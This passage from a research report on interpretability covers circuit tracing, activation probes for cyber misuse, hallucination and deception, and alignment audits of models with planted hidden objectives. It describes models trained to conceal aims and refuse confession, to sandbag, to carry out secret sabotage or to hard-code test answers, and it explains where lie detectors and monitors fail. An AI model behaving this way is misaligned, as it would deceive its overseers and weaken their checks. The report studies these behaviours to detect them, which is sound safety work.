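4. Near the end of the line, they activate features that make "rabbit" the likely next token.

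The results of the interventions were consistent with this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to lead up to "habit". Suppressing the features for both words and adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the ending, but only when they did it at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 percent of cases.

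*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead.

### Explanation, intervention and new inputs

The rhyme can support three different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
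|---|---|---|
| Explaining an output after the fact | Haiku wrote "rabbit" because "rabbit" features were active at the line break | Little, unless someone also intervenes |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Without the "rabbit" features, the line will end in "habit" | The line still ends in "rabbit" |
| Predicting behaviour on a new input | Given a first line that nobody has tried, Haiku will end the second with a particular word | Haiku writes a different word |

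A developer who wants to skip a test needs predictions about new inputs, which are the kind of prediction the 2025 experiments support least. Researchers can build a graph only after running the model on the prompt, because error terms and attention come from that run. To draw conclusions about another prompt, they have to argue that the same mechanism will operate there.

The evidence for explanations is better but patchy. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often the method works.

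Predictions about interventions have the strongest support. The 70 percent figure is useful because it comes from a random sample of 25 poems, which the researchers had not picked for their clear graphs. But it measures the effect of altering the model, which users don't do.

One arithmetic example comes closer to a prediction about new inputs. In the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for a "9 plus 9" feature, the model's output changed to 1998. The feature therefore had the same role in a very different text. But the researchers found that text by looking at where the feature was active, rather than by predicting that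 it would be active there.

### How accurately graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the measured effects with those the graphs implied. Over 20 prompts, the average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order of size.

Some of that agreement may be automatic, because with attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to change the features it feeds directly in the way the graph shows. Checking whether the change then passes through later features to the output is more informative, and the substitute does worse on that test. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the substitute and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the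 size of the changes.

The case studies are also fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually alter several features together, try different layers and keep the one where the intervention has the largest effect. They often have to set features to the negative of their normal values, because setting them to zero changes too little.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Haiku's computation correctly identified which part of the calculation an intervention would break, but did not reliably predict the resulting number. Haiku computes a rough total, near 92, in parallel with the exact last digit, and combines them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered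 91.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for tracing its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had found by tracing.

### Missing pieces, random networks and chosen prompts

The error terms are a weakness because they contribute to the output but nobody can interpret them. In one case, the model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

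Holding the attention fixed leaves other steps out of the graph. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" labelled the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, since that happened through attention.

Researchers test mechanisms by intervening on the original model, so these gaps do not invalidate the mechanisms they have confirmed. The gaps matter more for prediction, since Ameisen and colleagues expect the transcoder to do badly on prompts unlike its training data.

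Another objection is that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the scans reported brain regions that predicted social emotions.

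Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a close relative of the transcoder, which splits a model's activations into features. They compared trained versions with versions in which they had fixed part of the method at random values:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
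| Changing the output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. So a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a method has found the right features.

There are partial replies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that a random network may preserve structure already present in the text. If so, a readable feature could be real but reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Interventions can also separate trained networks from random ones. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used features to push a small open model towards a chosen rhyme. In the trained model, this raised the rhyming word's probability almost ten-million-fold,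 from nearly zero to 0.48. With random or shuffled weights, the same procedure raised it at most 99-fold, leaving it negligible.

The case studies are weaker evidence of reliability because they are, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, a biased sample of successes. The researchers present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say they fixed their labels and groups of features before measuring the interventions. That defence is reasonable, since one well-tested poem is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so or what it does on the prompts whose graphs made no sense.

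### The rhyme test on other models

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. The rhyme result has only partly carried over to other models.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in the open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a". Only the largest model did this kind of task consistently. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

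At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhyming. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so there was little sign of the preparation seen in Haiku.

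Jacopin tested still smaller models, with up to 2.6 billion weights, and found no plan at the line break. In one model, adding a word's features there made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not affect the rhyme at the end. Because those features might have been the wrong ones, Jacopin also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

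Jacopin thinks this limits where the Haiku result applies but doesn't refute it, since Haiku is far larger. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's activations, supports that reading. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the probes were more accurate at the line break than at the next position, and the difference grew from 0.11 at one billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. Hanna and Ameisen point out, however, that information a probe can read may not affect the output. A developer would therefore have to look for the mechanism again in each new model.

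### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should count as a way of evaluating models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" would look identical on those texts to one that responds to "male". Researchers would need new inputs to tell which kind of neuron they had found, and whether the model was choosing a person's gender from their profession.

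One way to score a feature's explanation is to have another model use it to predict which tokens will activate the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that such a score can depend little on the explanation. A small model trained for the task scored 0.526 on features it had not seen before, and 0.438, or 83 percent as much, when retrained without explanations. The active token tended to be in the middle of the stored text snippets, so guessing the middle token scored 0.716. On ordinary stretches of text, the model's score fell to 0.193. Another scorer depended much more on the explanations, keeping only 6 percent of its score when they were shuffled. Even a sound score only measures how well a feature's activity can be predicted, and predicting what the model will write takes a further step.

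Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested predictions of outputs directly. They trained 270 very small networks to classify strings of brackets, using strings for which two rules always gave the same answer:

| String | Equal numbers of each bracket? | Properly nested? | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | No | No | Yes |
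| `))((` | Yes | No | No |

All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in training, so ordinary tests could not show which rule each had learned. On strings like the last one, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used a cruder shortcut based on the first bracket.

Li and colleagues used only the familiar kinds of string to look for attention that picked out the places where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far. Networks with this pattern usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the pattern gave information about behaviour on those strings that accuracy on familiar strings did not.

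When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, networks with one version of the pattern got worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with the other version got better. The second version predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the pattern interfered with it. Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on new strings. The effect of an intervention on familiar inputs may therefore poorly predict what a mechanism does on new ones.

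The method would be hard to apply to a commercial model. Li and colleagues could learn which patterns went with which rule because they had hundreds of networks and knew the possible rules in advance. A developer usually has one large model and no such list. Li and colleagues did find a similar link between patterns and rules in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

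Li and colleagues also cite two studies in which causal analysis did help with unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted a language model's errors on unfamiliar ones better than features without such a role. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined the attention patterns a model uses for a counting task, worked out a specific way to make the model fail, and confirmed it with an input that acted like a visual illusion. This was a prediction about a new input, but they designed the input around a mechanism they had already found, so its success doesn't show whether they could predict failures that arise from other mechanisms.

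## Reading harmful requests, errors and deception from a model's activations

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how a model reaches an output. A probe, the small classifier introduced at the start, estimates only one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers can measure how often it is right on inputs they did not use to build it. How far a developer can trust the result depends largely on the supply of reliably labelled examples. There are plenty for harmful requests and invented facts, but very few for deception.

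### From activations to a score

A linear probe converts its weighted sum of activations into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x values are the activations at one layer for one token, the w values are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A real layer has thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5, then z is 1.5 and p is 0.82.

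Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over the labelled examples. The penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A score of 0.82 gives a penalty of 0.20 if the request was harmful and 1.70 if it was harmless, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Training does not change the language model.

Lowering the probe's alarm threshold catches more harmful cases (a higher detection rate) but also flags more harmless ones (a higher false alarm rate). Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

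### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose a probe detects 95 percent of harmful transcripts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful. In a million transcripts, the probe catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

If 1 transcript in 100 were harmful, the same probe would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real. The AUROC would be identical in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking users automatically.

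The probe can still help decide which transcripts to examine more closely. Suppose a slower classifier runs only on the flagged transcripts, has the same two error rates, and makes mistakes unrelated to the probe's. It would process 1 percent of the traffic and confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones. In practice the two classifiers will share some mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

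### Harmful requests in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed the probes that the company has since put into its public service. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate ones look similar, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked or a programmer asking the model to check code for weaknesses.

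The researchers chose each probe's threshold by weighting its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones too, including some padded with computer code to around a million tokens.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
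|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Probe chosen for further work | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The plain linear probe looked reasonable on short prompts but missed almost every long attack, because it averages scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an average above zero. If the prompt has 500 tokens, the average is +1.2 and the probe flags it, but if it has 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

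Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to set off an alarm, as the second row shows. As a compromise, the chosen probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest. Training another design directly on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

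The chosen probe did worse on some other kinds of input. It missed 26 percent of harmful conversations that ran over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because it uses activations that have already been computed. When Kramár and colleagues passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide and overlapped for most of the combinations they compared.

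Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not raise an alarm.

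A probe of this kind on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. On real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The full system used about an eighth as much computing as an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

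That flag rate is 500 exchanges per million. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct, which may be acceptable when an error means one refused answer. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through. The evidence on that comes from people paid to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about the combined system, but it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

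The newest misuse probe reads the activations of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it at the company Reflection AI and described it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe has about 350,000 weights and carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, so that it would learn where in a conversation the harm occurs.

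The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in new transcripts, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, detected 72.7 percent. At that setting, the probe also flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless transcripts, many of which were deliberately difficult, and falsely flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The probe was trained on long tasks, and its advantage mostly disappeared on isolated requests. There it detected 79 percent of harmful requests and flagged 5.7 percent of harmless ones, compared with 76 percent and 2.9 percent for Kimi K3.

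The labels came from a language model's answers to a series of policy questions about each chunk. Where the answers conflicted, Alfano and colleagues left the chunk unlabelled and excluded it from scoring. That is sensible for training, but it means the test omits many of the borderline cases on which any classifier would do worst.

Running the probe on the same four graphics processors as the agent reduced the agent's output by 4.8 percent with 64 users at once. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss to 0.6 percent.

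### Invented names, dates and citations

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucinations. Anyone can check a name or a citation against outside sources, so labelled examples are again plentiful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had models write long factual answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained probes to give a high score to at least one token in each invented item.

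On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trained changes to the language model raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It scored 0.71 and needs far more computing.

At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the stronger probe found 72 percent of the invented items. In an answer with 45 genuine details and 5 invented ones, it would catch three or four invented details and wrongly flag four or five genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever the score rose too high. They had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce errors meaningfully, and they judged the method not reliable enough for production.

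Some of the measured error probably comes from the labels. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84 percent of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unaltered details.

The probes remained accurate on medical questions and could often identify wrong answers to mathematics problems, though they were trained on neither. But probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The probes also target invented items, so they may miss a false claim that connects two real people.

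A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text that another model had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Developers can therefore share training data. The result also suggests that the probe mostly responds to signs that a statement is doubtful, whoever wrote it, and reveals little about whether the model that wrote the statement "knew" it was inventing something.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

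All these probes read raw activations. Probes can instead read features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts that people can often interpret, but two studies found that this works about as well as using raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the features with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. The features at first seemed to help in spotting misleading correlations and poor datasets, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared features with raw activations for detecting deception and also found similar performance. A developer who only wants an accurate detector therefore has little reason to add a sparse autoencoder.

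### Probes trained on instructed lying

A reader can judge from a request's text whether it is harmful, and can check whether a citation exists. Whether a model is lying is harder to establish, because it depends on what the model itself takes to be true, which nobody can look up.

Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by instructing models to lie. The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The model reads a true scientific statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and the probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. The statement is true both times, so the two cases differ only in the instruction.

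The probe nevertheless appeared to detect more realistic deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96 percent at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, detection fell to 73.2 percent. If 1 transcript in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would produce about 73 true alarms and 10,000 false ones per million transcripts.

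Such a probe may not even respond to lying. Von Klinski and colleagues had language models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In their first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could score well just by detecting the character. In the second, both answers followed the same description of the character.

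They also built a test in which the false answer follows an instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "[11]" and "(13)".

| Probe | Character against assistant | Both answers after the same description | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instructed pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
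| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These are AUROC figures for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.17 means the probe usually ranked the false answer as more honest, so it was probably responding to obedience. Models usually obey the instruction to be honest, so obedience and truth are hard to separate in ordinary training data.

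Von Klinski and colleagues broke that link by adding training examples in which the system prompt requires wrong answers. Their probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising because they designed the training data for it, but its high score on the characters is more encouraging. Other misleading cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for misleading cues, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same description.

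### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, collects lies told in different ways and for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed near chance in many of its settings. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of them with the model Mistral Small 3.1:

| Setting | Linear probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same setting |
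|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The model denies knowing the user's gender, after training to know it and keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The model picks a wrong answer when a right one would help build a weapon | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, the activations clearly contained information that separated honest from dishonest answers. A probe trained on other lies did not detect it, and in two settings mostly scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also compared more complicated classifiers, which improved on a linear probe only in some cases. The choice of training examples made a larger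 difference than the choice of classifier.

One response is to build a separate probe for each kind of deception, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes. But the developer would need examples of each kind in advance, and would have none of a new kind.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap between instructed and trained lying. Across 31 models, detectors generally did better on instructed lies as the models became more capable. On models trained to hide a behaviour, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 (chance is 0.50) for detectors that did not use the model's written reasoning.

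### Why trustworthy examples of deception are scarce

Low scores like these may mean that the detector failed, or that the statements labelled as lies were not lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

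Some misleading behaviour is a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, which misleads a predator without any plan to do so. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what an opponent may believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To test this, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

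Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one common test, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a breach to conceal, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but it also narrated the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may have been playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone, like an actor on stage.

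A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had in some sense accepted this, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and a perfect lie detector should not have flagged it.

Researchers can sometimes use a model's written reasoning as evidence of deception, since a written plan to mislead leaves little doubt. But a test made from such cases can only measure how well a probe detects deception that the model puts into words. A developer could often catch such deception by reading the reasoning, and would need a probe most when the reasoning omits the plan.

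These problems limit what a high score on instructed lying can show. One probe might respond to an instruction to lie, and another to the model contradicting what it represents as true. If every lie in the test follows an instruction, both probes score perfectly, but only the second would detect the model later deceiving someone without being instructed to. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, not that such detectors will fail.

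### Detecting knowing falsehoods

The strongest results so far come from detecting statements that the model takes to be false, rather than detecting intent. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a falsehood. In nearly all of those, the model contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a search result, so a reader can check the label without guessing at the model's beliefs. They estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

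The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They compared the probe's score when the answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a probe caught at least 25 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

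That false alarm rate applies to single steps. If an honest agent took 100 steps and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the figure, but the researchers also set the threshold on the test data, so the rate could be higher on new data. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

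These agents were still following instructions. A test on political questions comes closer to unprompted lying. Some models developed in China answer sensitive questions falsely on some attempts and truthfully on others, even though the prompt doesn't tell them to lie. On 90 such questions, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is much better than the earlier detectors did, and it shows that a probe trained mostly on simple contradictions can detect falsehoods that the transcript alone would not expose. The probes also did well on most of a set of models trained to deny a planted objective. But training may have taught the Chinese models to repeat an official position automatically, so the results on political questions may not carry over to deception that a model plans for its own ends.

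A developer can estimate a probe's false alarm rate closely because honest transcripts are easy to collect, but measuring its detection rate requires confirmed cases of deception. Even if researchers found 20 undisputed cases of unprompted strategic deception and a probe caught all of them, the probe could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such cases, at 95 percent confidence. That calculation also assumes that the 20 are typical, but confirmed cases are likely to be the less well hidden ones.

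## Audits for hidden objectives and for conduct that changes under test

Confirmed cases of unprompted deception are rare, but researchers can make test cases. They train an undesirable behaviour into a model, then ask someone who hasn't been told what it is to find it. They call this search an alignment audit, and they can score it because they know the answer.

### The auditing game of March 2025

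Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. The researchers invented flaws for reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

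Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the training data.

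It is hard to tell from this how much interpretability contributed. The three teams had two advantages at once, and the training data contained documents that explicitly described the reward models' flaws, so a team could have learned about the flaws from a text search. An undesirable objective that arises in ordinary training would probably leave no such documents. With only four teams, the one failure would have fallen on the fourth team a quarter of the time even if the extra access had made no difference.

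In a later game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) hid models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Prompting the models and reading their outputs was not enough to identify them.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in 56 models

Human teams are scarce, and nobody can repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some of the models oppose AI regulation when specific laws come up, and others give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally.

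The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaves this way, and then told the model it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something. So the researchers trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The milder training only gave the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stricter training also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one and two ways of hiding it, there are 56 models in total.

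The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts on each target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

This scoring is generous because in a real audit, the agent would have ten suspected behaviours and no known answer to check them against. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

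### Tools that helped the auditing agent

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, five of which used the target's internals. The best tools did not use them:

| Tool, besides ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
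| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The first three tools make the target write something other than a normal answer. The target can continue raw text outside any conversation (text completion), write the user's next message, or continue an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen (prefilling). The target was trained not to confess in its replies as an assistant, so it may still reveal a secret in other text. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the auditor.

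The tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. On targets that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On targets trained on conversations, they hardly changed it (33.5 to 34.4 percent). On targets given the stricter training, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

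Two of these tools did better than the others, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other made a confession more likely by adding a direction to the activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

But the tools did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. An activation oracle led to 14 successes on the same model, and two of the tools with helpers led to 15. This model was among the 12 the researchers had used to develop their tools, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

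### Why a tool that works alone may fail in an audit

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output gave information about the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the reason is that a judge who knows the answer can easily recognise a clue to it, while an auditor has to think of the answer first.

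One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a good clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Agents made a similar mistake with plain text. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became more and more excitable during a conversation, but the agents mistook this behaviour for flattery.

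Agents also left good tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents prefilled the target's response, they often chose opening words it would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can do harm by drawing attention away from better methods. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditing agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, that agents using only chat almost never raised.

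Some of this gap reflects the limits of one small agent, Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve, and the agents available in late 2026 are much stronger. But stronger agents would also learn more from ordinary chat, so interpretability tools would not necessarily do better by comparison.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

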